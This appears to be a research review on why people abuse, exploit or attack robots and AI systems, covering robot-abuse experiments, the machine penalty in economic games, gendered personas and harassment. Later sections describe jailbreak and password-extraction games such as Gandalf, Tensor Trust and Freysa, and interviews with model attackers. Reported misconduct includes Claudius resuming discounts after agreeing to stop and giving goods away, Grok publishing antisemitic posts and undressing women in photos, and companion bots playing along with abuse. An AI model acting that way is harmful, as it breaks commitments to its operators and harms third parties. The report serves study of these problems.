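In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) studied how people behave when ordered to harm a robot. Their first experiment copied Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter told people to give a learner electric shocks for wrong answers. They replaced Milgram's learner, an actor who received no shocks, with a robot that had a face, moving arms and a synthetic voice. Twenty students and staff at a Dutch university taught the robot pairs of words and had to raise the voltage by 15 volts after each shock. As the voltage rose, the robot shook more violently, told them that the shocks hurt and eventually refused to go on.

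In Bartneck and Hu's experiment, all twenty people kept shocking a robot up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version of Milgram's experiment they followed, where the victim was a person. Participants showed compassion for the robot, but always continued when the experimenter urged them to. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people treat social machines just as they treat one another. The comparison is loose, though, because Milgram's results were decades old and came from different participants. The experiment also had no silent robot for comparison, so it can't show whether the robot's pleas had any effect. Bartneck and Hu cite a study by Slater and colleagues in which people gave shocks to a virtual character. Everyone who couldn't see the character went to the maximum, compared with 17 of the 23 who could, so visible distress may stop a minority of people.

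In their second experiment, Bartneck and Hu gave 25 design students a flashlight and a small crawling robot that followed light. For some students, they had adjusted the robot's sensors so that it steered badly. After three minutes, a computer always announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and said to kill the robot so that it couldn't pass on its genes.

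Students hit the "stupid" robot about three times as often as the "smart" one. This may not show that apparent intelligence restrains people, because the number of blows is a poor measure of cruelty. The students had to continue until the robot stopped moving, so someone who tapped it reluctantly might have needed more blows than someone who smashed it at once. Bartneck and Hu also suggest that some students may have killed the robot with a single hard stroke out of mercy, or spared the smarter one because it looked more expensive. The final level of damage didn't differ reliably between the two robots. A faulty camera lost the sound for two thirds of the participants, so the researchers could not measure how long people hesitated.

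The robot's intelligence may have affected how the students carried out the order, but all 25 robots ended up damaged. The experiment also concerned only the capacity to act, because steering well towards a light is no sign that a robot can feel. Some students still seemed to sympathise with the robot. One called it a "poor boy" and another said it was innocent. In the few videos with sound, almost everyone laughed or giggled while destroying it, which Bartneck and Hu interpret as a sign of discomfort, as in Milgram's studies.

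People seem more willing to spare a machine when they are under less pressure. Keijsers and colleagues describe an experiment by Briggs and Scheutz in which participants had to tell a small robot to knock down a tower it had just built. They were less likely to insist if the robot protested emotionally than if it was silent. In another experiment, people hesitated longer before switching off a robot that had been both intelligent and agreeable. Yet Horstmann and colleagues found that a robot's objection to being switched off worked better when the robot had otherwise shown no social behaviour. The protest may have been more striking because people didn't expect it from such a robot. If so, a friendly persona could make a machine's objections less effective.

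### Condemning abuse and joining in

The second experiment in *Pay Them No Mind* measured disapproval and conduct in the same people. Keijsers and her co-authors gave 67 people on a university campus ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized toy robot that chirps and roams around a table. Beforehand, each person read either that Vector could think and feel or that it couldn't. The tasks included stroking it, calling it a bad robot and shaking it upside down. Afterwards, participants chose one of four reviews for the laboratory to display beside Vector at an open day. All four were favourable, but two were condescending, including one that said "He knows he's just a silly little robot".

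People who had read that the robot Vector had a mind condemned mistreating it more than people who hadn't (3.98 versus 3.57 out of 5), but they were no less likely to choose a condescending review. Their choices gave no sign that the description protected the robot, even though their stated opinions suggested it would.

In an unplanned analysis, the researchers also found that, oddly, people who condemned mistreatment more strongly were more likely to pick a condescending review. The odds roughly tripled for each extra point of condemnation. Keijsers and her co-authors suggest that a right to protection may not include a right to respect. There may be a simpler explanation. One of the supposedly humiliating reviews called Vector "not the brightest" but also "an adorable robot companion", so people who had grown fond of the robot might well choose that review and also object to anyone shaking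 it. Raters in a pilot study had found that review only about half a point more condescending than its alternative.

The experiment is weak evidence about abuse, because choosing a patronising review is much milder than threatening a chatbot or kicking a delivery robot, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group of 67 people. The description may also have been too unconvincing to change behaviour. In another pilot study, it raised people's belief in the robot's mind from 1.90 to 2.64 on a five-point scale, so even those who had read about the robot's feelings mostly doubted them. A stronger belief might restrain people more. Still, the result gives a provider no reason to expect users to behave better just because they disapprove of abuse in a questionnaire.

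### Insults, power and threat

Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, counted verbal abuse, which is closer to what chatbots receive. Participants talked online to a virtual robot that looked either more or less human, some of them after an exercise meant to make them feel powerful. In research on people, feeling powerful makes others seem less human and so easier to mistreat, and the researchers expected the same with robots.

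Participants who saw less mind in the robot tended to reply more aggressively, which fits the argument that seeing a mind in a machine protects it. A human-like appearance alone did not predict aggression. Contrary to the theory's predictions, feeling powerful did not make people see less mind in the robot, and when the robot looked less human, participants who felt powerful abused it less than others did.

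The researchers failed to change how much of a mind people attributed to the robot, so the link between low mind attribution and abuse is only a correlation. People who had been rude to the robot may have decided afterwards that it couldn't think or feel, to excuse their behavior. If so, persuading them that it had a mind might not have stopped them.

Power might have its surprising effect because robots make people feel threatened and a feeling of power counteracts this. A follow-up experiment tested this idea with 143 people who dealt with a virtual robot online and 74 who dealt with a real one in a laboratory. The robot guessed the emotions shown by faces in pictures. After each guess, the participant set its energy supply from 0 to 100, and low settings dimmed its lights and slurred its speech. Some participants were teachers who decided the correct answers, while others were assistants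 who had to accept answers given to them. Some also saw a video that ended with warnings about robots taking jobs and AI getting out of control.

Among assistants who had not seen the warnings, those who attributed more mind to the robot punished its mistakes less. In the statistical model, someone at the top of the mind scale would leave the robot about 40 points more energy than someone at the bottom. Among assistants who had seen the warnings, the relationship reversed, and someone at the top would leave it about 28 points less. Attributing more mind to the robot made much less difference among teachers. People were also generally gentler with the real robot than with the virtual one, except for teachers who had seen the warnings.

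The reversal suggests that seeing a mind in a machine can lead people to treat it worse as well as better. People may find a thinking robot pleasant until they hear that it could take their jobs. Fiske and her co-authors described a similar pattern in how people treat human groups seen as competent but cold, cooperating with them in good times and attacking them in bad ones. If that explanation applies here, people treated the robot worse because it seemed capable of acting. But the experiment can't confirm this, because its scale combined questions about thinking and feeling. The warnings also had no detectable effect on how threatened people said they felt, so it is unclear why the warnings changed anyone's behaviour. Cutting a robot's power after a wrong answer also isn't quite the same as abuse, because the task asked participants to give it negative feedback.

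The rival argument gets some support from conversations in which nobody asked users to punish anything. *What's to bullying a bot?* analysed 283 conversations with Cleverbot, a public chatbot, and found more verbal aggression and sexual comments when the chatbot appeared more human-like. Perhaps users found it more rewarding to insult a chatbot that answered like a person. But the insults could also have made the chatbot seem more human, since it may seem more human when it snaps back than when it makes small talk. Randomly assigning users to more and less human-like versions of the same chatbot would help to separate these explanations.

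### Children in a shopping mall

Some of the clearest cases of unprompted abuse involve children and Robovie, a human-like robot that researchers tested in a Japanese shopping mall. People blocked its way and kicked it. Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had abused it. According to Keijsers and colleagues, most of these children had abused the robot despite seeing it as more like a human than a machine, and about half thought it could perceive its environment.

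These answers don't fit either argument well. Human-likeness didn't protect Robovie from these children, and neither did the belief, held by about half of them, that it could perceive its surroundings. But roughly half appear to have abused it while thinking it was unaware of them, and few would have done so if cruelty were rewarding only when the victim seems to notice. Children may enjoy making a robot stop or turn round without believing that it minds. Also, nobody thinks an automatic door can suffer just because it detects people, so the children who thought Robovie could perceive its surroundings may not have thought it could feel pain.

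The interviews covered only children who had abused the robot, so they can't show whether attributing a mind to it made abuse more or less likely. The belief would look protective if nearly all the children who left the robot alone had thought it could perceive them, but would seem to encourage abuse if hardly any had.

Brščić and colleagues tried a defence that did not depend on what children believed about the robot's mind. They programmed the robot to move away from people shorter than 1.40 metres, because children were more likely than adults to abuse it. This was moderately successful, although the rule presumably also kept the robot away from some children who only wanted to greet it.

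## Why compliant and feminine personas are exploited and insulted

A robot in a shopping mall can move away from a child who looks likely to kick it, but most AI systems can't avoid anyone. Their makers train them to be helpful and patient with every user, which should protect them fairly well if people repay kindness with kindness. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people do, mostly with games for small sums of money in which a player can work with a partner or take advantage of it.

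### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best known of these games, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) used the payoffs below in *Algorithm exploitation*, with each point worth two US cents.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 70, partner gets 70 | You get 0, partner gets 100 |
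| **You defect** | You get 100, partner gets 0 | You get 30, partner gets 30 |

You earn more by defecting whatever your partner does. But if both players defect, they each get 30 points instead of the 70 they could have had.

People may defect out of greed, to exploit a partner they expect to cooperate, or out of fear, because they distrust the partner and expect to be cheated. To tell these motives apart, Karpus and colleagues also asked participants what they expected their partner to do.

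### Trusting a machine and cheating it

Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments in which nearly 2,000 participants played with either an anonymous human or an AI agent and knew which. The researchers programmed the AI to cooperate as often as human players had in the same position. They had suspected that participants would cooperate less with machines because participants expected machines to be selfish.

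In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 49% of participants cooperated with a human and 36% with the AI. The difference in their expectations was smaller and could be due to chance, as 59% expected the human to cooperate and 52% expected the AI to. Among participants who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI.

The difference was much larger in the Trust game. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. When the first player trusted them, 75% of second players shared with a human, but only 34% shared with an AI. They had expected similar rates of cooperation from humans (79%) and the AI (83%).

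Participants seem to have cheated the AI for the money rather than because they enjoyed beating a machine. The researchers tested this with a game called Stag Hunt, in which a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have by cooperating. In this game, 86% cooperated with a human and 80% with the AI, a difference that could again be due to chance.

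In the last experiment, the partner could do the participant a favour that brought the partner no extra reward and left it open to betrayal. Among participants who received this favour, 43% repaid a human and 22% repaid the AI. Those who betrayed the AI also reported less guilt than those who betrayed a human.

The Trust game results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The Prisoner's Dilemma result is weaker because it reached significance only on a one-sided test.

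These experiments count against the idea that users will treat a system well if they trust it. The participants trusted the AI about as much as people but treated it worse. Among humans, warmth tends to attract help, but in these games, expecting the AI to behave well also gave people reason to think they could safely take advantage of it. Karpus and colleagues warn that if companies and lawmakers advertise AI as benevolent by default, people may find it easier to exploit.

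People were still more likely to cooperate with the AI when they trusted it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 28 of the 52 people who expected the AI to cooperate did so themselves, compared with 8 of the 49 who expected it to defect. A provider would therefore gain nothing by making its system seem untrustworthy. But people who expected their partner to cooperate were less likely to do so themselves when that partner was an AI than when it was a human.

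Researchers call this tendency to cooperate less with machines the machine penalty. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) suggests that people give a machine "weaker claims to reciprocal treatment", even when it cooperates. One possible reason, according to Karpus and colleagues, is that people think a human who cooperates has resisted temptation and deserves something in return, while an AI has only done what its makers designed it to do.

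The participants may not have done anything wrong, since a program can't spend its points and taking them may hurt nobody. But in some of the later experiments, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. *Exploiting the machine*, a 2025 working paper by Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in Spain in which an artificial agent played on behalf of a human. When people played the Prisoner's Dilemma only once, they cooperated with the agent as readily as with a human. When they played it repeatedly, they cooperated less with the agent, and they were more likely to exploit it when they expected it to cooperate.

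The single games showed no penalty, which conflicts with the 2021 result, so the size of the effect must depend on details of the experiment. The repeated games matter more to a company that puts an AI agent in charge of refunds or bookings, because they suggest that customers may cheat the agent even when they know a person will bear the loss.

### Different treatment in Japan

People exploit machines more in some countries than in others. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma, with translated instructions and similar payments. They compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games for the 2021 paper. The table shows how many people cooperated.

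| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player in the Trust game | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

None of the Japanese differences was statistically significant. Japan may still have a small machine penalty, since its 10-point gap in the Trust game was in the same direction as the American one. The researchers had predicted that Japanese participants would also exploit the AI, though perhaps less than Americans did.

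Japanese players who had exploited a cooperative AI also reported more guilt than Americans who had done so, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Karpus and colleagues mention Japan's tradition of animism and earlier research in which more Japanese than Americans believed that robots could feel emotions. This would fit the argument that seeing a mind in a machine protects it, but Karpus and colleagues didn't ask the players whether they thought the AI could feel anything. The researchers also note surveys in which Japanese people viewed robots less positively than Westerners did.

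Greater trust can't explain why the Japanese players cheated the AI less than the Americans did. In the Trust game, 70% of the second players in Japan expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 83% in the United States.

### Partners that always give in

If people exploit machines because they expect no consequences, a machine that sometimes stands up for itself should do better than one that always gives in. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, with 1,152 people who exchanged messages with a partner before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some played other humans, and the rest knowingly played AI agents with one of three personas. The cooperative persona tried to help its partner, the selfish one served its own interests, and the fair one balanced the two, slightly favoring itself.

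People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with humans, and significantly less with the cooperative and selfish agents. The cooperative agents consistently kept their promises, while the fair agents occasionally broke theirs. Participants took advantage of the cooperative agents despite rating them as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners. This is direct evidence against the argument that a likeable system is safer.

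These results don't show that designers should make AI systems break promises, because the personas also wrote different messages. The fair agents reached agreements to cooperate more often than the others. Participants also expected other people to cooperate with the fair agents, but were split over whether others would repay the cooperative agents or exploit them. These expectations were the strongest predictor of how participants behaved. A persona might therefore get people to cooperate by making it seem normal, without cheating anyone.

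A newer experiment, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), found no machine penalty when people could talk to the AI. Its 234 participants played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, most of them against a chatbot running on GPT-5.2. People cooperated with the chatbot in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat with it and in 84% when they could chat once before each game. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human, but that gap had largely disappeared by the last games.

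The results probably differ because Anwar and Georgalos kept players with the same partner for several rounds, while Wang and colleagues gave them a new one each time. The GPT-5.2 chatbot almost always started by cooperating, but when someone cheated it, it retaliated for longer than human players did, which gave players a reason not to cheat it. The cooperative agents in the earlier experiment had no chance to punish anyone and seem unlikely to have done so anyway.

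Most commercial assistants are in the weaker position because a customer can start a new conversation at any time, and a bank, for example, would not want its chatbot to punish rude customers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with each individual user, exploitation of these systems "may become the rule".

### The shopkeeper that gave everything away

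*Project Vend* describes Anthropic's 2025 trial of such an obliging agent. Working with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was supposed to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office's messaging service.

Anthropic's staff talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. When someone pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were employees, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days. The shop lost money, and Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

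Later that year, Anthropic let *The Wall Street Journal* try a similar machine in its newsroom. The journalists persuaded it to cut its prices to zero, and it gave away most of its stock. It also ordered a PlayStation and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Anthropic then installed a new version supervised by a second AI, but the journalists got free goods from that one too. In its own offices, Anthropic had more success making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price.

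These customers could exploit Claudius without disliking it. They seem to have found it funny, and getting a free snack from a machine was part of the fun. In this report's terms, they attacked the deployment and its owner but not the character, so a friendlier persona would not have stopped them.

The trials are weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would behave this way. Anthropic's employees knew they were taking part in an experiment, and the company had invited the journalists to test the machine. Neither group had reason to think it was hurting anyone. A small shopkeeper who couldn't afford the losses might get more sympathy, although the Spanish experiment suggests this sympathy would have limits.

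### What a gender label changes

Companies often give their most obliging systems a female voice or name. According to Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, the makers of three of the four best-known voice assistants presented them as female. This raises the question of whether people exploit such systems for being feminine or for being obliging.

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) asked 402 people in the United Kingdom to play single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a series of partners. The partners differed only in a label and an icon, which presented each one as a human or an AI, and as female, male, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. The table shows how often people cooperated and why they defected. The last two columns combine human and AI partners.

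| Partner's label | Cooperated with AI | Cooperated with human | Defections that were exploitation | Defections that were distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 55.0% | 62.2% | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| Male | 40.3% | 39.1% | 18.4% | 81.6% |
| Non-binary | 47.5% | 52.5% | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| No gender | 48.5% | 49.0% | 36.7% | 63.3% |

Bazazi and colleagues conclude that people exploited female AI partners and distrusted male ones, much as they did with humans. Of the people who defected against an AI, 41% were exploiting it, compared with 30% of those who defected against a human. However, AI partners labelled female received more cooperation than any other AI partners.

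The exploitation figures can mislead because they are shares of defections, and people defected much less against female partners. Based on the published rates, about 28% of people who expected their partner to cooperate exploited a female partner, and about 28% exploited a male one. The figures were 34% for non-binary partners and 31% for partners without a gender. By this measure, the female label led more people to trust their partner, which gave more of them the chance to cheat, but it didn't make people more willing to cheat a partner they trusted.

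This comparison also combines human and AI partners, so it could hide a difference that applies only to AI. Female AI partners did receive less cooperation than female humans, while the other labels showed no reliable gap between humans and AI. Still, the result suggests that people exploit a feminine persona partly because they expect it to be nice, which is also why they cooperate with it.

### Insults and sexual harassment

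Insulting a chatbot brings the user no money, so exploitation can't fully explain abuse. *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners* (De Angeli and Brahnam, 2008), one of the first detailed studies of such abuse, analysed conversations with Jabberwacky, a chatbot that people could talk to online for entertainment. It reported that 10% of the word stems in the conversations were abusive and that about 11% of the sample dealt with hard-core sex.

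An earlier paper on the same chatbot, *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities* by De Angeli and Carpenter, shows how they arrived at these two figures. The researchers took 146 conversations from a single day in November 2004, including every one in which the user typed more than 20 messages. They listed the 147 nouns, verbs and adjectives that users typed most often and classed about 10% as offensive. The 10% is therefore a share of common words, not the share of messages that contained abuse, which could have been higher or lower. The 11% refers to 14 conversations that were mainly about sex.

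Carpenter created Jabberwacky, a chatbot that learned its replies from its users. It often claimed to be human and accused users of being robots. Some called it a liar when it contradicted itself, and one called it a slave and demanded, in capitals, to know its name. De Angeli and Carpenter suggest that users saw themselves as masters and the chatbot as their slave, and that this made abuse normal in this setting. De Angeli and Brahnam thought the conversations weakened Reeves and Nass's claim that people treat computers as they treat one another. In their view, people treated the chatbot as something between an object and a human.

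*Gender affordances of conversational agents* (Brahnam and De Angeli, 2012) analysed logs from nine chatbots, some presented as male, some as female and one as a robot. Users directed more sexual attention and more swear words at the female chatbots, and applied negative stereotypes to them more often. According to De Angeli's summary of the study, users were also less inhibited when a chatbot had a gender at all. Because the study was not a randomised experiment, other differences between the chatbots or their users may have contributed to these results.

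Voice assistants drew attention to how systems reply to harassment. For Nextgov's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa* (2017), a journalist made sexual remarks to Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home. The assistants mostly evaded the remarks, sometimes thanked the speaker or flirted, and rarely objected. *#MeToo Alexa* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2018) compared systems more systematically and found that commercial ones mainly avoided answering harassment. Chatbots that had learned from data often replied incoherently, and some could seem flirtatious or became aggressive. The researchers trained their own chatbot on data with offensive examples removed, but it had the same problems.

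In 2019, UNESCO made this a political issue with its report *I'd Blush If I Could*, named after a reply Siri once gave to a sexist insult. New Statesman (2021) reports that UNESCO complained that assistants "model acceptance and tolerance of sexual harassment and verbal abuse". It advised companies to stop making assistants female by default and to program them to discourage gendered insults. According to *Let's Change the Subject* (2019), UNESCO's central argument was that submissive and flirty replies from female systems reinforce the idea that women are subservient.

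UNESCO was mainly concerned about how these exchanges might affect attitudes to women. Whether submissive replies cause more abuse of the assistant is a separate question. The tests of Siri and its rivals can't answer it, because the testers wrote the abuse themselves and recorded only the replies.

### Lee Luda

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda combined several of these features. The start-up Scatter Lab launched it in December 2020 as a cheerful 20-year-old female student who would chat like a friend. It attracted hundreds of thousands of users within weeks. Some sexually harassed it and traded advice online on how to get sexual conversations past its filters. Lee Luda also made hostile remarks about lesbians, Black people and disabled people. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021, during a further scandal over the private messages the company had used to train it.

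Users may have harassed Lee Luda because the chatbot was new and famous, as well as because its persona was young, female and eager to please. Those who got it to say something shocking could share the result, as users had with Tay. They attacked its safeguards as well as its character. The public anger was partly about what the chatbot said to others and how Scatter Lab had treated people's data.

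Scatter Lab relaunched Lee Luda in 2022 with the same young female persona but a new language model, stricter filters and penalties for users who persisted with abuse. The company evidently believed it could manage the abuse without changing the character. If the rate of harassment fell after the relaunch, that would suggest the persona alone had not caused it, although the penalties would also have driven away some of the worst users.

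### Companions that play along

Companies sell companion chatbots as friends or partners, and obliging behaviour is part of the product. For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations with these chatbots that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. An automated moderation tool flagged extreme content in about 27% of them, including harassment, sexual content and violence.

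When users wrote extreme messages, the chatbots played along with roughly 60–70% of the sexual and violent ones and about 45% of the harassing ones. Polite refusals made up less than 10% of replies, except on self-harm, where they made up about 12%. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the replies, and its labels matched those of human judges only 61% of the time.

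Chu and colleagues write that users "overwhelmingly initiate" the harmful exchanges, but their counts support this less clearly than "overwhelmingly" suggests. In the first message of a screenshot, users crossed the threshold for harassment 827 times and chatbots 679 times. In the second, chatbots crossed it 780 times and users 529 times, and chatbots still crossed it more often in the third and fourth. Some of those chatbots were presumably responding to harassment from users. But a screenshot usually shows only about five messages from a longer conversation, so the hostility may have started before the first message shown.

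The screenshots also make abuse look more common than it is, because people post what they find shocking or funny. Other users often responded to the worst examples with jokes, which gives people a reason to produce more such examples. Some of the harassment was part of a story. In one exchange, the user announced a murder and the chatbot called the user a monster. The moderation tool can't distinguish abusing a chatbot from writing a violent scene with it.

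The study documents obliging replies to abuse, but it can't show that such replies encourage abuse. That would require comparing these chatbots with similar ones that refused, and separating users who arrived hostile from those who became hostile later. The two groups are also hard to separate in the logs of Microsoft's chatbot Zo.

### Gender, low status or submissiveness

A typical voice assistant is feminine, does a servant's job and rarely objects to anything. Because these features usually occur together, complaints about abused assistants can't show which of them matters. Systems with only some of these features are more useful evidence. Users abused Jabberwacky even though it argued, refused orders and accused people of being robots. Claudius had a man's name, and people exploited it because it gave in.

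The best evidence suggests that submissiveness leads people to exploit AI agents. Wang and colleagues varied how much the AI protected its own interests and found that people took more advantage of an agent that always cooperated than of a fair one. Bazazi and colleagues varied the gender label and found that people cooperated more overall when the agent was labelled female. A company worried about customers cheating its refund agent should therefore think more about when the agent is allowed to refuse than about whether it has a female or male name.

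Gender probably matters more for sexual harassment than for other insults. Users directed more sexual attention at female chatbots than at male ones, which low status alone doesn't explain unless people also see female chatbots as lower in status. Giving an assistant a male or neutral voice might reduce sexual remarks without reducing other insults. The evidence is observational, though, since it comes from logs.

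The low-status explanation has the least direct support. De Angeli and Carpenter inferred it from users' wording, but a user who types "slave" may be angry about a useless answer. Keijsers and Bartneck's experiment also offers little support, since feeling powerful made people less abusive to a machine-like robot. But feeling powerful in general may differ from seeing a particular chatbot as one's servant.

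An experiment could separate the three explanations for insults by varying only a chatbot's name (male or female), its role (assistant or supervisor), and whether it tolerates rudeness or objects to it. Researchers would need to assign these versions at random, count the insults, and give participants a reason to lose their temper, such as mistakes by the chatbot, because few people insult a system that has just done what they asked.

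## Stated purposes that draw attack: challenges and grievances

People exploited obliging systems, such as Anthropic's shopkeeper, because those systems gave in easily. Other systems attract attackers because they resist or because of the job they do. In these cases, the stated purpose may matter more than the persona. It can set a challenge in which breaking the system is the goal, as when a company announces that its chatbot is guarding a password. It can also provoke a grievance if the system represents something people oppose, as when a company introduces meal-delivery robots and couriers expect to lose work.

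Challenges and grievances attract different people. People who take up a challenge usually like the technology and would be disappointed if the system broke immediately, while people with a grievance may never have used it and would be glad to see it fail for any reason.

### Games built to be broken

*Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes an online game in which a language model keeps a password secret and players must get it to reach the next level. The game opened in May 2023, and by the time the paper appeared, more than a million people had sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses. They had spent a combined 25 years playing, or about 13 minutes and 40 messages each.

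In another game, Tensor Trust, each player writes instructions for a language model that guards a virtual bank account, then tries to talk other players' models into opening the accounts they guard. The designers let players read every attack on their own account so that they could repair their defences (*Tensor Trust*, 2023). Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, counted 415,644 attacks on other players between June 2023 and February 2024, and 7.9% of them succeeded.

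Freysa was an AI agent in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency. In November 2024, its makers challenged the public to persuade it to hand the pot over. Players paid a fee for each message, and the fee rose as the contest went on. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 people made 482 attempts before one of them won. By then a message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*.

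| Game | What the model guarded | People attacking | Attempts | Attempts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | A password | Over 1 million | Over 40 million | About 40 |
| Tensor Trust | Other players' virtual money | 3,244 | 415,644 | About 128 |
| Freysa | About $47,000 | 195 | 482 | About 2.5 |

Freysa offered the largest prize and received by far the fewest attempts per person. The fee probably deterred people, but the contest also ended as soon as somebody won, while players of the other two games could continue for months. Freysa refused 481 of 482 attempts, a much better record than the Tensor Trust accounts had, but its one failure lost the entire prize. A successful attack in Tensor Trust took at most a tenth of the victim's balance. Judging the damage therefore requires knowing how much each successful attack takes as well as how often attacks succeed.

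These numbers show that many people will try to break a language model when invited. We can't infer from them how many would attack a bank's chatbot, because the players were doing what the provider had asked, risked no penalty, and helped researchers improve defences. Even in Tensor Trust, 2,085 of the 5,329 recorded accounts never attacked another player, though some of their owners may have lost interest after signing up.

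It is also unclear how much the role of guard contributes to attacks. The game Gandalf shares its name with a fictional wizard famous for blocking a bridge, but it also offers levels to complete and a clear sign of success. A company that called its customer-service bot a guardian would be copying the role without the levels or the sign of success.

### Why people attack language models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models on their own initiative rather than as part of a game. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the people who posted most about the subject online, then asked each one to suggest others. The group included a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems), several academics, an artist and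 an inventory manager at a cannabis farm.

Most of them attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described idly wondering what a model would do and getting stuck on the question for an hour or two. One challenged friends and family to get a model to say something outrageous, such as recommending cannibalism.

Some also wanted an audience or a job. One had gained about 100,000 views by posting ChatGPT's version of a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. The request was harmless, but it shows that a surprising reply could attract a large audience. Another admitted hoping that somebody would pay for this kind of work.

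Many also had moral reasons. They worried about misinformation, automated hacking and products that a stranger could hijack by typing a sentence. One wanted developers to know about a weakness because "there are some applications that you shouldn't build". People with this motive would say they were attacking the safeguards to protect the public.

When the people interviewed by Inie and colleagues described what they were doing, they most often compared the model to a fortress, with walls to get round and guards to get past. Dislike of the character is not among the main motives the study reports. One interviewee defined the activity as getting a model to do something its creators did not want. For someone who thinks this way, any restriction is a target, whatever the chatbot's manner. A kinder persona might make them more polite but would give them no reason to stop.

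The motive is also older than chatbots, and people have acted on it against targets that had no persona. Inie and colleagues mention Robert Tappan Morris, who in 1988 released a program that brought down the early internet "simply to see if it could be done". Many people broke the copy protection on computer games as a hobby.

The interviews are better evidence of why enthusiasts attack models than of why criminals do. The researchers recruited people who shared their results openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. They also defined the activity they were studying as non-malicious. The interviews took place when the technology was new, and curiosity may motivate fewer attacks now that chatbots are ordinary office tools.

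### Claims of security and promises of freedom

A company that boasts about its security may invite attacks without meaning to. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed was annoyed by how confident Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was that he could keep powerful AI under control. This seems to have given the interviewee a reason to attack, because they wanted the public to see that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately".

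One person's remark is weak evidence for a general rule. Curious people would probably test a modest company's chatbot too, and customers have good reason to want to know how secure a product is. The safest wording is probably a dull description of which attacks the company has tested and where to report new ones. This gives people less to disprove than a claim that the product is unbreakable, and it gives conscientious people something useful to do with what they find.

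Other companies advertise their systems' lack of restrictions. Elon Musk's company xAI introduced its chatbot Grok in 2023 with "a rebellious streak" and a promise to answer "spicy" questions that most other systems would reject. In July 2025, Grok published antisemitic posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Around New Year 2026, users publicly asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and it often complied until X restricted the feature.

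An edgy stated purpose should make a chatbot less of a challenge to jailbreak, because it has fewer limits to break and breaking them is less impressive. It also advertises the chatbot to people who want offensive material. A request that would be a jailbreak attempt on another chatbot may be ordinary use of one that promises few limits. The provider could therefore record very few jailbreaks while users did a good deal of harm, mostly to other people, such as the women in the photographs.

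Grok's slogan can only partly explain its posts of July 2025. xAI had also instructed the model beforehand not to avoid politically incorrect claims, so its behaviour had changed along with its image. Like Tay, Grok also answered in public, which let users show off whatever they had got it to say.

### Robots on the pavement

Grievances are easiest to observe in the street, where people meet AI systems they never chose to use. Companies such as Coco, Starship and Avride send small wheeled robots along American pavements to deliver takeaway meals. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes a year of attacks on them. In Los Angeles, a crowd surrounded and beat a robot. In Miami, a man tried to throw one off a bridge. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves knocking one over and slamming it on the ground, and their video received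 nearly 2.5 million views.

The Sacramento men captioned their video "Protecting the world from AI", which may have expressed a real grievance or may have been a joke meant to get attention, as when people post a chatbot's most shocking reply. Public anger about AI can also give people an excuse to attack a robot when they would have enjoyed doing it anyway. A caption is therefore poor evidence of a motive. The absence of a stated grievance is also poor evidence, since most people who kick a robot don't publish their reasons.

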